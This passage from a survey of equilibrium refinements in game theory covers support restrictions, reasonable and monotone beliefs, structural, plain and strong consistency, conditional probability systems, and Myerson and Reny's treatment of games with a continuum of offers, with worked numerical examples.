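| Strong | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A weak entrant always launches and stays small. A strong entrant that launches always expands, but it prefers to sell if it expects a fight.

No equilibrium satisfies the support restriction. Suppose first that the strong type always sells. The incumbent then infers from a launch that the entrant is weak, and under the restriction it must still believe this if the entrant expands. It would ignore the expansion, so the strong type would rather launch and get 3. Now suppose that the strong type sometimes launches. Only strong entrants expand, so by Bayes' rule the incumbent is certain after an expansion that the entrant is strong. It fights, so the strong type would rather sell.

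Without the restriction, the game has a straightforward sequential equilibrium. The strong type sells, the weak type launches, and the incumbent would fight any expansion because it would conclude that the entrant was strong after all. This fits Madrigal and colleagues' second finding, that support restrictions can exclude "very salient equilibria".

Nöldeke and van Damme (1990), in *Switching Away From Probability One Beliefs*, used repeated signalling games to argue more broadly against the restriction. They called it "rather dubious" in principle and found that it generally forces types to behave alike too often.

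Suppose an employer pays a worker 2 more in each period in which it believes the worker has high ability. In every period, the worker can get a certificate, which costs a high-ability worker 1 and a low-ability worker 3. If there is only one period, only a high-ability worker should get the certificate. Now suppose there are five periods, and the employer can never change its mind once it is certain of the worker's ability. If the certificate proved high ability in the first period, a low-ability worker could pay 3 once and collect 10. The two types therefore cannot separate completely before the last period.

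If the employer can change its mind about a worker's ability, it can expect a new certificate in every period and infer low ability whenever one is missing. Imitating a high-ability worker then costs 3 and brings in only 2 each period, so the types can separate from the start. High-ability workers have to keep earning certificates to maintain their reputation. Nöldeke and van Damme see no reason to dismiss equilibria with such changes of belief, arguing that they may reflect real reputation effects.

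### Mistaking a dominated choice for success

*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) also raises the question of whether certainty can be undone. Two players take turns choosing between a safe option that pays nothing and a risky one that costs money to try. The risky option is either good or bad. A good one succeeds with a fixed probability on each try, and a bad one never succeeds. Players see each other's choices but not each other's results. One success proves to the player who gets it that the option is good, and that player's strictly best choice from then on is to keep choosing it.

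Renault and colleagues construct a sequential equilibrium in which a player who sees a rival make an unexpected choice usually becomes certain that the rival has succeeded, even if that choice was the safe option, which a successful player should never take. The observer then chooses the risky option forever, whatever the results. This deters deviations because the rival learns nothing more from the observer's choices.

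Consistency permits this belief because successful players may tremble far more often than unsuccessful ones. Its only restriction here is that no player can infer that a rival has succeeded if that rival has never tried the risky option.

Renault and colleagues therefore require "reasonable" beliefs, defined by two rules:

- If the rival chooses the safe option, all the rival's earlier tries must have failed.
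- If the rival then chooses the risky option on the next turn, that choice says nothing about success.

Suppose the option is initially good with probability 1/2 and a good option succeeds half the time. One failure lowers the probability that the option is good to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/5. If each player has tried the option once, one of them has failed, and the other then chooses the safe option, the player who failed must now put the probability at 1/5. In the equilibrium with the strange beliefs, that probability could jump to 1.

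The first rule applies even to a player who was already certain of the rival's success, so reasonable beliefs can violate the support restriction. In an earlier study by Heidhues, Rady and Strack, where players could also talk, however, a player convinced by a rival's announcement stayed convinced even when the rival went back to the safe option. Renault and colleagues designed their condition to exclude such beliefs.

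For any given strategies, only one system of reasonable beliefs is consistent. Equilibria with reasonable beliefs always exist but sometimes require randomisation, whereas the game always has a sequential equilibrium without randomisation.

The restriction also narrows the predictions. Suppose, in the same example, that a success is worth 4, each try costs 1, and payoffs lose 10% of their value each period. If results were public, the players would stop after three failures, although four tries would be best for them jointly. When results are private, players may make more tries in order to encourage each other. Let *N* be the jointly best number of tries. If the initial belief is high enough for a lone player to experiment, every equilibrium with reasonable beliefs and no randomisation has more than *N* − 2 and fewer than 2*N* tries on a bad option. Some Nash equilibria have close to 2.3*N*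 tries.

Reasonable beliefs also imply that nobody tries the risky option once their belief falls below an "encouragement cut-off", the belief at which a try is just worthwhile if it leads the rival to make one more. In the example, this cut-off is about 0.117, compared with 0.154 for a player acting alone.

Several existing refinements, including an extension of the intuitive criterion to longer games, would also lead to reasonable beliefs. But most were not designed for games without a fixed end, so Renault and colleagues state the restriction directly.

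### Concealing the best evidence

The standard tests are less helpful in *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026). Each generation receives one private signal about whether effort pays off and may inherit signals from the previous generation. It then chooses how hard to work and which signals to pass on, but it cannot invent signals. Every generation wants the next one to work hard, and so to be optimistic. The message gets through with probability δ, and the next generation cannot tell a failed message from an empty one.

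Suppose there are three kinds of signal, with these probabilities:

| Signal | If effort pays off well | If it does not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Good | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Bad | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Antić and Pei prove that there is an equilibrium in which people pass on only good signals and hide great ones. If someone unexpectedly disclosed a great signal, the next generation would suspect that person of hiding many bad ones. Because a person could be hiding any number of signals, this suspicion can outweigh the great signal. Antić and Pei know of no standard refinement for signalling games that rules out such equilibria.

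Their monotone belief condition compares disclosures that contain the same number of signals. If one disclosure can be turned into another by replacing signals with more favourable ones, the second must make the next generation more optimistic. In symbols, let *h*ⱼ and *h*ⱼ* be the numbers of signals of kind *j* in two disclosures of equal length, with the most favourable kind first. The belief after *h* must be higher than after *h** if

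*h*₁ + … + *h*ₙ ≥ *h*₁* + … + *h*ₙ*

for every *n* below the number of kinds, with strict inequality for at least one *n*. This rules out the equilibrium with only good signals, because someone with one good signal and one great signal would disclose the great one instead.

When messages are very likely to get through, people pass on only the most favourable kind of signal in every strict equilibrium that satisfies the condition. (An equilibrium is strict if each planned choice is better than every alternative.) The same result holds if Antić and Pei instead require people to disclose all their signals above some threshold and hide the rest.

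To see why good signals disappear, suppose people disclosed both great and good signals. Any number of hidden bad signals could lie between one disclosed signal and the next. Each additional disclosure therefore reveals another possible run of bad signals. An extra good signal multiplies the odds that effort pays off well by

2 × (1 − 0.7δ) / (1 − 0.3δ).

The 2 comes from the good signal, and the fraction comes from the possible run of bad ones. If δ is 0.5, the result is about 1.53, so disclosure helps. If δ is 0.95, the result is about 0.94, so hiding the signal is better. The two effects balance when δ is 10/11. A great signal is still worth disclosing when δ is 0.95, because doing so multiplies the odds by about 1.87.

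The monotone condition allows more than one equilibrium. People might disclose every great signal, none, or only up to some maximum number. If a threshold is required and δ is close enough to 1, people disclose either every great signal or nothing.

Hart, Kremer and Perry's truth-leaning refinement, another plausible restriction, leads to the opposite conclusion about good signals. It requires the next generation to believe that anyone who makes an unexpected disclosure is hiding nothing. Someone with a single good signal could then raise the next generation's belief above the prior by disclosing it, which an empty message would not do. Good signals could therefore not stay hidden, so for δ close to 1 no strict equilibrium satisfies both this requirement and either of Antić and Pei's conditions.

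The conditions can also rule out the more informative equilibrium. If great signals are very rare, the next generation may learn more when people pass on only good signals.

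## Disputes over consistency and conditions that do without trembles

Game theorists who add restrictions to sequential equilibrium think that consistency allows too many beliefs. Others object to consistency itself, questioning what trembles mean, why they should be independent, why all players should explain a surprise in the same way, and what to do when there are infinitely many possible offers.

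### What trembles mean

Bonanno says that sequential rationality has a clear meaning, but he calls consistency "purely technical". The sequence of trembles exists only in the analyst's calculation. A responder who receives an unexpected offer has no reason to think about this sequence, and the definition uses no evidence about the mistakes people actually make.

One reply is that trembles do not stand for mistakes. Myerson and Reny (2020) make this point in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Signals*, citing Kreps and Wilson's original article. According to Bonanno, Kreps and Wilson were trying to capture minimal belief revision, the idea that people should change their beliefs as little as possible when surprised. Plausibility orders express this idea without trembles and lead to the same beliefs. Anyone who rejects consistency must therefore reject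 something more specific than trembles, such as the rule that an unexpected action is equally surprising at every history in an information set.

Kreps and Wilson also offered a more concrete justification, claiming that every consistent belief is structurally consistent, meaning that Bayes' rule would produce it if the players had been using some other strategies. A surprised player could then conclude that the others had been playing differently than expected and name the strategies they had been using instead.

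### Explaining a surprise by another strategy

Kreps and Ramey showed that this claim is false. Streufert's twins are a simple example. Consistency allows a parent who hears giggling to assign probability 1/2 to each girl having giggled alone and 0 to both having giggled. But if the girls giggle independently with probabilities *g*₁ and *g*₂, and either could have giggled alone, then both probabilities are positive, and so is *g*₁*g*₂, the probability that both giggled. Therefore no alternative strategies produce the parent's belief.

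Kreps and Ramey also found that an alternative strategy's explanation of the past can conflict with what the player expects to happen next. Milchtaich describes one of their games, in which chance determines whether three players move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1. None of them learns the order. The first player can quit, ending the game, or proceed, giving player 2 the move. Player 2 chooses L, R or P, and P keeps the game going so that the last player can quit or proceed. Players 1 and 3 cannot tell whether they are moving first or last, so each has only one information set.

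In every Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 3 quit for certain, and player 2 never moves. This requires player 2 to plan to play L and R with probability at most 1/3 each, and therefore P with probability at least 1/3. Let *p* be the probability player 2 assigns to player 1 having moved first. P is optimal only if *p* is between 1/3 and 2/3. For example, these limits would arise if P paid player 2 an amount of 2, L paid 3 if player 3 had moved first and 0 otherwise, and R paid 3 if player 1 had moved first and 0 otherwise.

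A belief of 1/2 is consistent because players 1 and 3 can tremble at suitable rates. But explaining it by a single alternative strategy for each player requires both players 1 and 3 to proceed with positive probability. Since they behave the same way whether they move first or last, the last player might then proceed too. Yet player 2 chose P assuming that the last player would follow the equilibrium and quit.

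The conflict remains for any positive probability of proceeding, however small. Taking the limit of trembles avoids the conflict because the probability of another deviation is then zero, but the odds between the two possible past deviations are still defined.

Kreps and Ramey's own version of structural consistency makes the requirement about the future explicit. At each information set, Bayes' rule must give the belief for some alternative strategies that meet two conditions:

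- play under the alternative strategies reaches the information set with positive probability;
- the alternative strategies agree with the original ones at that set and at every later set that play could still reach, whatever the player moving there does.

In their game, the beliefs *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 meet these conditions, but neither supports the equilibrium. The beliefs that do support it violate the conditions.

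They remedy this by allowing averages. A belief system is *convex structurally consistent* if, at every information set, its belief is a weighted average of structurally consistent beliefs. The weights can differ between information sets. Player 2 can now think that either player 1 proceeded and player 3 would quit, or player 3 proceeded and player 1 would quit. Every consistent assessment has this weaker property.

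Milchtaich strengthens the result by showing that it is enough to average the beliefs that come from minimal sets of deviations. These minimal explanations never imply a future deviation, because play must have passed through every action in the set before reaching the information set, and with perfect recall it cannot return to the places where players took those actions. In Kreps and Ramey's game, the two minimal explanations are that player 1 proceeded and that player 3 proceeded. An agnostic equilibrium would have to be optimal under each separately, so this game has none.

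However, averaging weakens the case for independence. If player 2 believes that exactly one of the other two players deviated from the plan, and then learned that it was player 1, they would know that player 3 had not deviated, so the deviations are correlated. Kreps and Ramey point out that once we accept this kind of correlation, other kinds may seem just as reasonable, including some that consistency forbids.

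### Whether deviations have to be independent

Merotto and Wolitzky accept the other kinds too. In their example, firms may have suffered a common shock, so a player might suspect that two deviations have the same cause. They propose *conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which puts no restriction on how past deviations are correlated.

The concept relies on a conditional probability system, which gives the probability of any event conditional on any other possible event, even one with a prior probability of zero. The probabilities given each condition must obey the usual rules. They must also satisfy the chain rule

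μ(*A* | *C*) = μ(*A* | *B*) × μ(*B* | *C*)

whenever *A* is part of *B* and *B* is part of *C*. In a conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the assessment is sequentially rational, and one such system over complete plays of the game generates all the beliefs. From any node that a player considers possible, the system must also predict that everyone will follow the equilibrium strategies.

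This definition does not mention trembles, but it can be restated in terms of them. Roger Myerson proved in 1986 that every conditional probability system is a limit of ordinary probability distributions that give every outcome a positive probability. Merotto and Wolitzky's concept therefore amounts to attaching trembles to complete plays, whereas sequential equilibrium attaches them to single actions.

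One can check the condition by giving each node a rank and a positive probability. At an information set, the player believes only in the lowest-ranked nodes, in proportion to their probabilities. From a node that the player considers possible, a planned action keeps the rank the same and multiplies the probability by the action's probability, while an unplanned action raises the rank. This resembles the method of orders, but there an action has the same order of smallness at every history in an information set, whereas here the same unplanned action can raise the rank by 1 at one node and by 2 at another in the same information set.

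The extra freedom can bring back equilibria that consistency rules out. Suppose that chance sets the quality in the hidden-quality offer and neither player learns it. We can give an unplanned offer rank 1 if the quality is bad and rank 2 if it is good, even though the proposer cannot tell the difference. The responder then believes that the offer is bad, so "stay out, reject" is an equilibrium again.

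A shock that explains two past deviations might also affect what players do next, so the correlation could extend to future play. Merotto and Wolitzky exclude this because their players always expect the equilibrium strategies from then on. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine allowed it in 1988, but the resulting concept is so permissive that it does not even guarantee subgame perfection. A defender of independence can reply that anyone who thinks a common shock is possible should include it in the game as a chance move. This makes the assumption explicit, but the analyst must foresee every shock that the players might suspect.

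### Whether players share one theory of surprises

Because consistency uses one sequence of trembles for everybody, two players who receive the same surprising information must draw the same conclusion. Bonanno states this as a separate assumption that all players have the same plausibility order, so they start with the same beliefs and would revise them in the same way. He compares this assumption to the common prior, the standard assumption in game theory that differences in belief come only from differences in information. Players can still disagree during the game if they observe different things.

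This assumption is easier to defend on the equilibrium path, where players may come to agree about a situation because they have seen it often. They cannot learn from experience to agree about an offer that nobody ever makes.

The assumption that responders share a belief about an unexpected offer can affect the outcome. Suppose the offer could be A or B, and the proposer will refrain from making it only if two responders would both refuse. Neither responder can see which offer it is. Responder 1 would refuse if the probability of A is below 0.4, and responder 2 would refuse if it is above 0.6. No shared belief makes both refuse, so they cannot deter the proposer. If each responder has their own theory of which offer was made, responder 1 can suspect B while responder 2 suspects A, and both refuse.

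Merotto and Wolitzky also define a version of their equilibrium in which each player has a separate conditional probability system. The players agree about the equilibrium strategies but may disagree about why a deviation occurred. This version allows equilibria that depend on disagreements that don't come from differences in the players' information. Requiring the players to share one system excludes these equilibria, but the justification is the usual argument for common priors rather than anything specific to trembles.

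### Reasonable beliefs and strategic independence

A different approach is to keep some of the independence that trembles provide but to state it directly as a rule about beliefs. Fudenberg and Tirole did this in 1991 for multi-stage games with observed actions and independent types. In these games, chance draws each player's type independently, and only that player learns it. The players then move simultaneously in each stage, and everyone sees all the actions before the next stage begins. As Watson summarises them, beliefs are *reasonable* if they satisfy three conditions:

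- after each stage, the belief about a player's type depends only on the public history before that stage and on that player's own action in it;
- the belief about each player's type follows from the previous one by Bayes' rule whenever the rule applies;
- beliefs about different players' types are independent.

Suppose that everyone thinks player 1 is strong with probability 0.6. Strong types bid high half the time and weak types a quarter of the time. Player 1 now bids high, while player 2 does something that no type of player 2 was expected to do. The history as a whole had probability zero, but Bayes' rule still applies to player 1:

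0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.75.

Player 2's strange behaviour cannot change the probability of 0.6, even if that probability is itself a belief people formed after an earlier surprise.

Sequential equilibrium implies all three conditions. Fudenberg and Tirole also proved that, in this class of games, reasonable beliefs that come from a single conditional probability system are equivalent to consistent ones. But many games about offers fall outside the class. Private offers are not observed actions, and a seller and a buyer who have both inspected the same product do not have independent types.

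For general games, Fudenberg and Tirole required a single conditional probability system over complete plays. They also required that every action have the probability the strategy gives it, even at nodes the players consider impossible, and that players cannot signal what they do not know.

These conditions still allow some correlation. In an example by Merotto and Wolitzky, firms A and B decide simultaneously whether to invest, and B can make a low or a high investment. Neither plans to invest. Firm C sees what A did and whether B invested, but not how much. Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions allow C to believe that an unexpected investment by B was low if A stayed out and high if A invested too, even though B did not know what A was doing.

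Pierpaolo Battigalli ruled out such beliefs in 1996 with a stronger condition. Let ζ be a conditional probability system over strategy profiles, where a profile specifies an action at every information set in the game. Divide the information sets into any two groups. Let *X* and *Y* be statements about the choices in the first group, with *X* a special case of *Y*, and let *W* be a statement about the choices in the second. Battigalli's independence property requires

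ζ(*X* | *Y* and *W*) = ζ(*X* | *Y*).

So learning *W* does not change the probability of *X*, even if *W* is a complete surprise. In the investment example, *X* is "B's investment was low", *Y* is "B invested", and *W* describes A's choice. C must hold the same belief about the size of B's investment whatever A did.

Battigalli proved that this property is weaker than consistency in general, but that it still guarantees subgame perfection in equilibrium. The two conditions are equivalent in games with "observable deviators", which roughly means that players can always tell who has deviated. But applied researchers have not adopted the property. Watson suggests this is because checking it seems as hard as finding a suitable sequence of trembles.

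### Updating one part of the game at a time

Watson's plain consistency is meant to be easier to use. It applies to one player at a time, and only to the step from one of that player's information sets to the next. The start of the game counts as an information set for every player.

Let *p* and *p*′ be a player's beliefs about the strategy profile at two consecutive information sets. Divide the choices in the game into two groups, as before, and let *Y* and *W* be statements about the first and second groups. Suppose that:

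- every profile that satisfies *Y* and *W* leads to the first information set;
- *p* gives "*Y* and *W*" positive probability and, conditional on it, treats the two groups as independent;
- *r* is a full list of choices in the second group that satisfies *W*, and every profile that combines *r* with choices satisfying *Y* leads to the second information set.

If *p*′ gives "*Y* and *r*" positive probability, plain consistency requires

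*p*′(*X* | *Y* and *r*) = *p*(*X* | *Y* and *W*)

for every *X* that is a special case of *Y*. If the choices in the second group were *r*, then reaching the second information set has taught the player nothing that separates one way of satisfying *Y* from another. The relative probabilities should therefore stay the same.

Watson illustrates the condition with a game in which player 1 makes an unexpected move. Player 2 does not see it and chooses *c*, *d* or *e*, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Player 3 then learns that player 1 has deviated and that player 2 chose *d* or *e*. Player 1's deviation had probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not apply to the whole event. But it does apply to player 2's choice, which was independent of player 1's. Plain consistency therefore requires player 3 to believe in *d* with probability

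0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4,

and in *e* with probability 3/4. Full consistency gives the same answer, because the tremble on player 1's move cancels.

Several other versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium put no restriction on this belief:

- Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, uses plausibility orders to define an equilibrium for any finite game that is stronger than subgame perfection and weaker than sequential equilibrium.
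- George Mailath's "almost perfect Bayesian equilibrium" applies Bayes' rule between two information sets, which may belong to different players, if the belief at the first gives the second a positive probability.
- Laura Doval and Jeffrey Ely require a single conditional probability system over strategy profiles. Merotto and Wolitzky prove that this is equivalent to their own definition.

These definitions do not help player 3 because no earlier belief gives that information set a positive probability. Everyone expects player 1 to follow the plan at the start, and player 2 still expects this when choosing among *c*, *d* and *e*. The definitions have no rule for updating beliefs about player 2's choice separately from beliefs about player 1's.

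Plain consistency also limits what the parent of the twins can believe. If one girl giggled, the noise is no evidence about the other, so the parent must keep believing that the other was asleep. Structural consistency would let the parent believe that both giggled.

Watson orders five consistency conditions from strongest to weakest. Full consistency is Kreps and Wilson's condition:

| Condition | What it requires |
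|---|---|
| Full | Beliefs are limits of those that Bayes' rule gives for fully mixed behaviour strategies |
| Strong | Beliefs come from a conditional probability system with Battigalli's independence property |
| Plain, applied everywhere | The equation above holds wherever its assumptions are met |
| Moderate plain | Players update each group of choices separately, but only where their information is one statement about the first group and another about the second |
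| Minimal | Players keep their own plans and use Bayes' rule for beliefs about others where it applies between their own consecutive information sets |

Minimal consistency is enough for the one-deviation property, and moderate plain consistency is enough for subgame perfection. The moderate version does not cover the twins example, because "one or the other or both" is not a separate statement about each girl.

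### Where the rival definitions are stricter

Plain consistency does not require different players to agree, or even one player's beliefs at different information sets to fit together. In an example by Merotto and Wolitzky, player A is expected to stay out but could make either of two other moves. If A does, B plays heads or tails with equal probability. C sees B's action but not which move A made. Plain consistency allows C to be certain of one move after heads and the other after tails, although B's action gives no information about A's move. It allows this because C's previous information set was the start of the game, when both of A's unexpected moves had probability zero.

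Doval and Ely's definition requires C to hold the same belief about A after either result, because one conditional probability system has to cover both cases and the coin is equally likely to land heads whatever A did. Each approach therefore rules out an unreasonable belief that the other allows. Plain consistency can allow beliefs that violate Bayes' rule after a deviation, while the other definitions can allow beliefs that violate independence between a deviation and another player's planned behaviour.

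Mailath's definition allows even a single system of beliefs to be inconsistent. Suppose either A or B could deviate. C sees who did and then tosses a fair coin, and D sees only the result. The definition allows D to blame A after heads and B after tails, because neither of D's two information sets comes before the other and C has a separate information set for each culprit. Doval and Ely's definition rules this out. Merotto and Wolitzky show that the two definitions coincide in multi-stage games with observed actions.

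Watson also describes a stronger form of moderate plain consistency, in which all beliefs come from one conditional probability system. In finite multi-stage games with observed actions and independent types, every equilibrium that meets this condition has the same outcome as some sequential equilibrium. The proof specifies beliefs and behaviour only at information sets that play can reach with at most one player deviating in each stage. It then uses a result from Watson's *Partially Constructed Sequential Equilibrium (Note)* (2023), which gives conditions under which such a partial construction ensures that a full sequential equilibrium exists.

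Watson takes no position on how widely analysts should apply plain consistency, so they can choose to impose it just where it helps. This makes the condition practical, but two articles that use the term "plain perfect Bayesian equilibrium" could rely on different assumptions unless each specifies where it applies the condition.

Applied articles often leave such assumptions unstated, as Watson found in the ten he examined. He adds that one of his own articles, from 1996, analysed only part of a game. These omissions matter because a prediction may depend on ruling out beliefs that the stated concept allows, as in the example where the responder distrusts an unexpected experiment.

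Myerson's well-known 1983 article has a related problem. It studies a player with private information who chooses a mechanism, a set of rules for communicating and making decisions. Myerson claims to study sequential equilibrium, but there are uncountably many possible mechanisms, so the usual trembles do not exist. He instead assumes beliefs that are essentially structurally consistent. Plain consistency implies beliefs of this form, which justifies his assumption. However, Myerson also does not check whether players would behave optimally after receiving a recommendation they had considered impossible, and plain consistency does not resolve this second problem.

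### A continuum of offers

Kreps and Wilson's definition requires strategies that give every action a positive probability. If an offer can be any real number from 0 to 100, no such strategy exists. At most two offers can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on, so only countably many of the uncountably many possible offers can have positive probability.

Myerson and Reny show that approximating a continuous game with a finite one can be badly misleading, even when the finite game seems realistic because real offers come in whole cents. In their example, chance sets θ to 1 with probability 1/4 and to 2 with probability 3/4. Player 1 does not see θ and chooses a number *x* from 0 to 1. Player 2 sees only *x* if θ = 1, or only *x*² if θ = 2, and guesses θ. Player 2 gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Player 1 gets 1 if the guess is θ = 1, whether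 or not it is correct.

Suppose that player 1 can choose only multiples of 0.1. Choosing 0.9 produces a signal of 0.9 if θ is 1 and 0.81 if θ is 2. No available number has a square of 0.9, so a signal of 0.9 proves that θ is 1, and player 1 gets an expected payoff of at least 1/4. The same argument works for any finite grid with at least one number strictly between 0 and 1, however fine it is, and player 1 gets exactly 1/4 in every subgame perfect equilibrium.

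With a continuum of choices, player 1 could choose the square root of 0.9, about 0.949. The signal would then be 0.9 when θ is 2, which happens three quarters of the time. Player 1 could similarly exploit any signal that persuaded player 2 to guess 1. Myerson and Reny show that player 1 gets 0 in every Nash equilibrium of the infinite game, a result the finite games never approach.

Another approach gives positive probability to every interval of offers, but not to every individual offer. This does not test behaviour after each offer, and some of the resulting equilibria are not even subgame perfect.

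Chance moves cause a further difficulty. Milchtaich discusses an example by Myerson and Reny in which player 1 chooses L or R. After L, chance draws a number uniformly from 0 to 1. After R, player 1 picks the number. Player 2 sees the number, but not whether chance or player 1 picked it, and then chooses L or R. Both players want their choices to match, but they prefer different matches.

It seems reasonable for both players to choose L, since no number should look suspicious. But chance produces any particular number with probability zero, so if only player 1 can tremble, the only explanation for the number is that player 1 chose R and picked it. Player 2 should then choose R after every number, and player 1 should choose R too. Milchtaich's agnostic equilibrium gives the same answer, although its definition applies to infinite games. He wonders whether the problem is an artefact of the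 model, since nobody can read or transmit an arbitrary real number with perfect precision. The problem disappears if there are only countably many possible numbers, each with a specified probability.

Myerson and Reny's solution starts from a description of sequential equilibrium that does not use beliefs. In a *conditional ε-equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by changing the rest of their plan, given any set of signals that they receive with positive probability. In a finite game, strategies belong to a sequential equilibrium exactly when, for every ε above zero, there are fully mixed conditional ε-equilibria arbitrarily close to them.

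To extend this to infinite games, Myerson and Reny replace the sequence of trembles with a net, a generalised sequence that need not follow the order 1, 2, 3 and so on. A suitable net has these properties:

- the players' strategies and the probabilities of chance moves both converge uniformly to the original ones;
- after any history, each available action has positive probability from some point in the net onward;
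- the same is true of almost every possible result of a chance move.

No single member of the net has to give every action positive probability. A strategy profile is a *perfect conditional ε-equilibrium* if there is such a net in which every member is a conditional ε-equilibrium of the game with the altered chance probabilities. Because chance can tremble too, player 2 can attribute a surprising number to chance as well as to player 1.

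The last step is to let ε go to zero. Myerson and Reny take the limit of the outcomes because the strategies may not have a useful limit, as in Van Damme's game without a sequential equilibrium. If the two types of proposer choose 0.99 and 1.01, the responder replies 2 and 0. Each type then gets 1.98, and neither can get more than 2. As ε shrinks, both choices approach 1, but the replies remain different. In the limit, the responder would have to give two different replies to the same number, which no strategy can do, but the limiting distribution of outcomes is well defined.

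Myerson and Reny prove that such outcome distributions exist for a large class of infinite games. In finite games, these distributions are exactly the sequential equilibrium outcomes. However, trembles by chance can support equilibria that seem unintuitive, so Myerson and Reny let the analyst specify which of these trembles are permissible.

Watson's plain consistency does not use limits. In an infinite game, it applies the same equation to conditional probabilities defined for continuous quantities. This lets one check a proposed equilibrium directly, but does not ensure that an equilibrium exists. Watson sketches an existence proof for one class of signalling games with finitely many types, and expects other classes to need their own arguments.
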